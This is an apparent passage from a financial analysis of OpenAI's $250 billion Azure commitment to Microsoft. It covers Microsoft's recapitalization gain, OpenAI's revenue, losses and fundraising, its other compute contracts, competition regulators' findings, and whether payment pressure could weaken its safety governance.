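Microsoft and OpenAI fit the definition, but Microsoft's investment can't account for most of its recent sales to OpenAI. By June 2026, Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. It received twice as much as it had paid in from OpenAI in fiscal 2026 alone, and another $10 billion in the September quarter. Microsoft paid in only about $0.2 billion in the first half of 2026, so by then it was funding very little of what OpenAI bought.

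The concern makes more sense if it includes other investors. OpenAI loses money, so it needs outside funding to pay its suppliers. In January 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was seeking $60 billion from companies including Amazon and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Nvidia could invest in OpenAI, OpenAI could pay Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft could use the money to buy more Nvidia chips. Each company would report real sales, but those sales would depend on investors continuing to fund OpenAI.

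The Anthropic deal has the same structure: Microsoft would invest up to $5 billion, and Anthropic would buy $30 billion of services. In both deals the purchases are much larger than the investment, but Microsoft still has an interest in the customer's success, which might make it more willing to renegotiate the contract than to enforce it.

### The $10 billion gain

Microsoft's profits for the December 2025 quarter included a pre-tax gain of $10.0 billion from its investments in OpenAI. In its quarterly report, Microsoft attributes the gain mainly to the recapitalization. The gain is not income from the $250 billion Azure commitment, which was made in the same quarter.

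Microsoft's percentage of OpenAI fell in the recapitalization because other investors received shares. Accounting rules treat this somewhat like selling part of the stake. For years, Microsoft had reduced the stake's value in its books by recording its share of OpenAI's losses. It now held a smaller percentage of a company with more assets, and under its accounting method this smaller stake was worth more than the old one. Microsoft recorded the increase as a gain, although OpenAI had paid it nothing.

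The gain made up about a fifth of Microsoft's pre-tax income for the December quarter. Earnings per share were $5.16 with the effects of the OpenAI investment and $4.14 without them. In the September 2025 quarter, those effects reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Operating income, which was $38.3 billion in the December quarter, is a better guide to Microsoft's sales to OpenAI because it includes what OpenAI pays for Azure and leaves out changes in the value of the stake.

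## OpenAI's ability to pay and its dependence on Microsoft

OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue in the September 2026 quarter, and Microsoft received about the same amount from OpenAI in that period. Investors' money covers OpenAI's other costs, including staff and other suppliers.

### Revenue and losses

This was an improvement on 2025, when OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion and its revenue was $13.07 billion. According to the accounts Zitron obtained, $10.6 billion of those expenses went on research and development, which he interprets as mostly model training. Another $6.0 billion was "cost of revenue", mainly the cost of serving customers. Microsoft accounted for about half of OpenAI's total costs that year.

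OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion is a better measure of what the business lost in 2025 than its net loss of $38.5 billion, which includes large changes in the value of investors' claims before the recapitalization.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's revenue in the September quarter of 2026 was almost three times that of a year earlier. But its losses grew too. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the quarter, including pay in shares, which uses no cash. It also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI could burn through $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027.

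Growth then seems to have slowed, though the figures cover only two months, which is too short to establish a trend. OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was approaching $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*.

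Some investors had been using a figure of about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that these investors had adjusted OpenAI's number upward to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. OpenAI's unadjusted number is a better guide to what it has available to pay its bills.

### Fundraising and the delayed share offering

Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI. The largest round closed in March 2026 with $122 billion of committed capital, at a valuation of $852 billion. Not all of that money arrived at once. Amazon, for example, started with $15 billion and made the remaining $35 billion of its planned investment conditional.

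The next round has been harder. In September OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and by early November it had received about $11 billion. In December, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI had given investors more time to join. The new valuation is still almost 50% above March's, but investors were willing to supply less money than OpenAI wanted.

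OpenAI will probably need much more. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), a company presentation from July projects that OpenAI will burn through $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. It began 2026 with about $25 billion in cash. The $122 billion and the full $20 billion would bring that to $167 billion, about $111 billion short of the projected burn. This shortfall assumes that every investor pays in full and that revenue grows as planned, from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030.

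OpenAI could raise the rest by selling shares to the public. It filed confidentially to do so in June 2026, but three months later its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out an offering that year. He told Fortune that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an "ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported a different but compatible reason in June, that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. By December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027.

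OpenAI had no public prospectus in mid-November, so details of the Azure obligation can't yet come from one. Borrowing is another option, since OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026, but lenders would also consider how much it had already promised its suppliers.

### OpenAI's other computing contracts

OpenAI's five largest known computing contracts total $730.4 billion, which matches the total in AIStockWire's November 2026 tally. The amounts below come from the companies' announcements.

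| Supplier | Amount | Length | Can OpenAI cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $300 billion | About 5 years | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Amazon | $138 billion | $38 billion over 7 years, $100 billion over 8 | Not disclosed |
| CoreWeave | $22.4 billion | About 5 years for the first $11.9 billion | Partly |
| Cerebras | $20 billion | First capacity due through 2028 | Partly |

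These are face values, and some are upper limits. They also include computing that OpenAI has already used.

OpenAI's own accounts give a similar total. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*, reports The Information's finding that OpenAI had about $665 billion of purchase commitments at the end of March 2026, mostly for computing. These commitments don't appear on its balance sheet because a company normally records a debt only once the supplier has delivered. OpenAI could hardly have reached $665 billion without counting much of the Azure purchase, which suggests it also regards the purchase as a real obligation, though the contract itself would be stronger evidence.

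Some other large figures reported for OpenAI shouldn't be added to the table because they may count the same spending twice. Stargate, the $500 billion data center program that OpenAI announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025, overlaps with the Oracle contract. OpenAI's agreements with the chip designers AMD and Broadcom may also overlap with its cloud contracts if a cloud company buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI.

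Data center leases raise the same problem. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer building for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas, reports a backlog of about $439 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found that SB Energy expects to recognize only about $1 billion of this as revenue within two years, and that its registration statement calls the figure "a hypothetical estimate". AIStockWire counts leases separately from cloud contracts because tenants often resell the space as cloud computing, so adding the two could count the same money twice.

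### Changes to the spending plan

OpenAI has revised its total spending plans at least twice. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of computing spending by 2030, which looked like a large cut. But the figure in the July presentation was about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030.

The periods differ, so yearly averages are easier to compare:

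- November 2025: $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year.
- February 2026: $600 billion over five years is $120 billion a year.
- July 2026: $856 billion over five years is $171 billion a year.

By this measure, the July plan reversed almost all of February's cut. Stan cautions that the July figure covers infrastructure as well as the computing counted in February, so part of the increase may come from the broader definition. But projected cash burn fell from $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July, partly because OpenAI expects partners to finance much of the construction.

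OpenAI's executives have mainly answered doubts about the company's ability to pay by pointing to growth. In November 2025, Altman said that annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of the year and reach hundreds of billions by 2030. He also said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centers. A year later, in response to the Financial Times' report on its fundraising, OpenAI said that annualized revenue had grown more than 70% in the third quarter.

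Growth partly explains how OpenAI could pay its suppliers. Its annualized revenue has more than doubled since Altman's forecast. But OpenAI needs several more years of fast growth to meet its contracts, and it was already behind its own target in November 2026.

### Comparing the Azure bill with revenue

If OpenAI spread the $250 billion evenly over eight years starting in January 2026, it would pay $31.25 billion a year, or 239% of its audited revenue for 2025. Eight years is the upper end of UBS's estimate.

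The early years would be easier to pay for if more of the spending came later. For example, the yearly bill could rise in equal steps from $10 billion in 2026 to $52.5 billion in 2033 and still total $250 billion. The table compares both schedules under different revenue assumptions.

| Year and revenue assumption | Revenue | Even bill | Rising bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, OpenAI's estimate | $35 billion | $31.3 billion (89%) | $10.0 billion (29%) |
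| 2027, OpenAI's projection | $105 billion | $31.3 billion (30%) | $16.1 billion (15%) |
| 2027, no growth after November 2026 | $50 billion | $31.3 billion (63%) | $16.1 billion (32%) |
| 2030, OpenAI's projection | $350 billion | $31.3 billion (9%) | $34.3 billion (10%) |
| 2033, no growth after November 2026 | $50 billion | $31.3 billion (63%) | $52.5 billion (105%) |

If OpenAI meets its projections, it will easily afford the Azure commitment within a few years, whether the annual payments are equal or rise over time. If annual revenue stalls at $50 billion, equal payments would take almost two thirds of it. Rising payments would take less at first but eventually exceed OpenAI's entire revenue, so paying later helps only if revenue keeps growing.

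The example leaves out OpenAI's older Azure contracts and the revenue share. It also treats all revenue as available for computing, although OpenAI also has to pay for staff and marketing. The rising schedule probably starts too low, since Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in one quarter of 2026.

OpenAI's other cloud contracts are a bigger problem than Azure alone. Spread evenly over their terms, Oracle's would cost $60 billion a year and Amazon's about $18 billion. Azure brings the total to about $109 billion a year, slightly more than the $105 billion of revenue OpenAI projects for 2027. The actual bill for 2027 should be lower, because Oracle has to build the data centers before OpenAI can use them. But by the time all three contracts reach full size, OpenAI will need either annual revenue well above $100 billion or much more outside funding.

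### How much OpenAI depends on Microsoft

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier to date, owns about a quarter of the company and has a license to use its models through 2032. It also named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report, and its Copilot assistants, which run on OpenAI's models, compete with ChatGPT for business customers. However, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI limits how far it would want to take this rivalry.

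OpenAI is now free to buy from other clouds, and about two thirds of the $730.4 billion is with companies other than Microsoft. OpenAI's dependence on Azure should therefore fall as Oracle and Amazon deliver more capacity, even if the amount it pays Microsoft keeps rising.

The purchase commitment matters most if OpenAI grows more slowly than planned. On the even schedule, OpenAI would buy about $156 billion of Azure services from 2026 to 2030, or 18% of the $856 billion of spending in its July plan. It might well buy that much without an obligation. If it cut its total spending to $600 billion, the same purchases would take up 26%. OpenAI would then have less room to choose a cheaper supplier, and it would owe money to Oracle and Amazon at the same time.

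The risk to OpenAI depends heavily on terms the companies haven't published. If Azure's prices fall along with the market's, OpenAI loses little by staying. If it agreed to fixed prices, it could pay too much for old chips while rivals rent new ones for less. OpenAI would have some bargaining power in that case, because Microsoft would probably rather slow the payment schedule than have a customer that can't pay.

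### What competition authorities found

In a January 2025 report, the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals required the AI companies to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for AI companies to switch clouds, give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information, and reduce other developers' access to computing and engineers. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law in the report.

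The $250 billion commitment is far larger than Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, so it goes well beyond the arrangement the FTC staff described. Its size strengthens the concern about switching cloud providers, even though the same deal lets OpenAI use other clouds.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for investigation under UK merger rules. It concluded that Microsoft had acquired "material influence" over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained actual control. It took into account that OpenAI had recently become less reliant on Microsoft for computing. The CMA stressed that it was ruling on its jurisdiction, not clearing the partnership of competition concerns.

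In July 2025, a CMA inquiry into the cloud market recommended that the authority consider investigating Microsoft and Amazon under the UK's newer digital markets rules. The inquiry was about cloud customers in general, not OpenAI in particular.

All three decisions came before the October 2025 agreement. Under the CMA's reasoning, OpenAI's freedom to use other clouds would weaken the case that Microsoft controls it, while a purchase of this size could strengthen it. But a large supplier doesn't control a company just because the company owes it money, and OpenAI's contract with Oracle is even larger.

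### Revenue and OpenAI's mission

No public evidence links the Azure commitment to any OpenAI decision about safety or the timing of a release. But if OpenAI must pay Microsoft a fixed amount each year, it could have an incentive to release new models sooner, because a delay postpones a model's revenue but not the bill. On the even schedule, OpenAI would owe about $7.8 billion during a three-month delay. The delay would cost it less than that, since its existing models would still be earning money. The incentive is weaker if OpenAI pays only for what it uses.

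Critics have long argued that OpenAI puts commercial goals first. Jan Leike, who had co-led one of its safety teams, resigned in May 2024, more than a year before the Azure commitment, and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen has argued that OpenAI's nonprofit parent doesn't act independently of the business it is supposed to control. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI companies in general were moving too quickly and irresponsibly.

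The best recent evidence that OpenAI is putting revenue first is a December 2026 memo from its president, Greg Brockman, which Bloomberg obtained. Constantin reports that Brockman told staff to treat "time-discounted revenue" as the company's main goal and to plan around six months instead of two years. Discounting means money earned sooner counts for more, so a delay lowers the total even if OpenAI has no fixed bill to pay. Brockman's stated reason was that OpenAI was about to become a public company, not that it owed money to suppliers, though OpenAI needs investors partly to pay for computing. He also said OpenAI would continue some long-term projects, such as drug development.

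OpenAI's main safeguard is the structure that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the public benefit corporation and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

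These conditions would let OpenAI delay a dangerous model even at great cost to its investors. It is less clear how well they would handle pressure from suppliers, because a director could argue, without mentioning shareholders, that missing a payment to Microsoft or Oracle would endanger OpenAI and therefore its mission. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the corporation's board when the new structure began, so largely the same people on both boards would have to weigh the payments against the safety risk.
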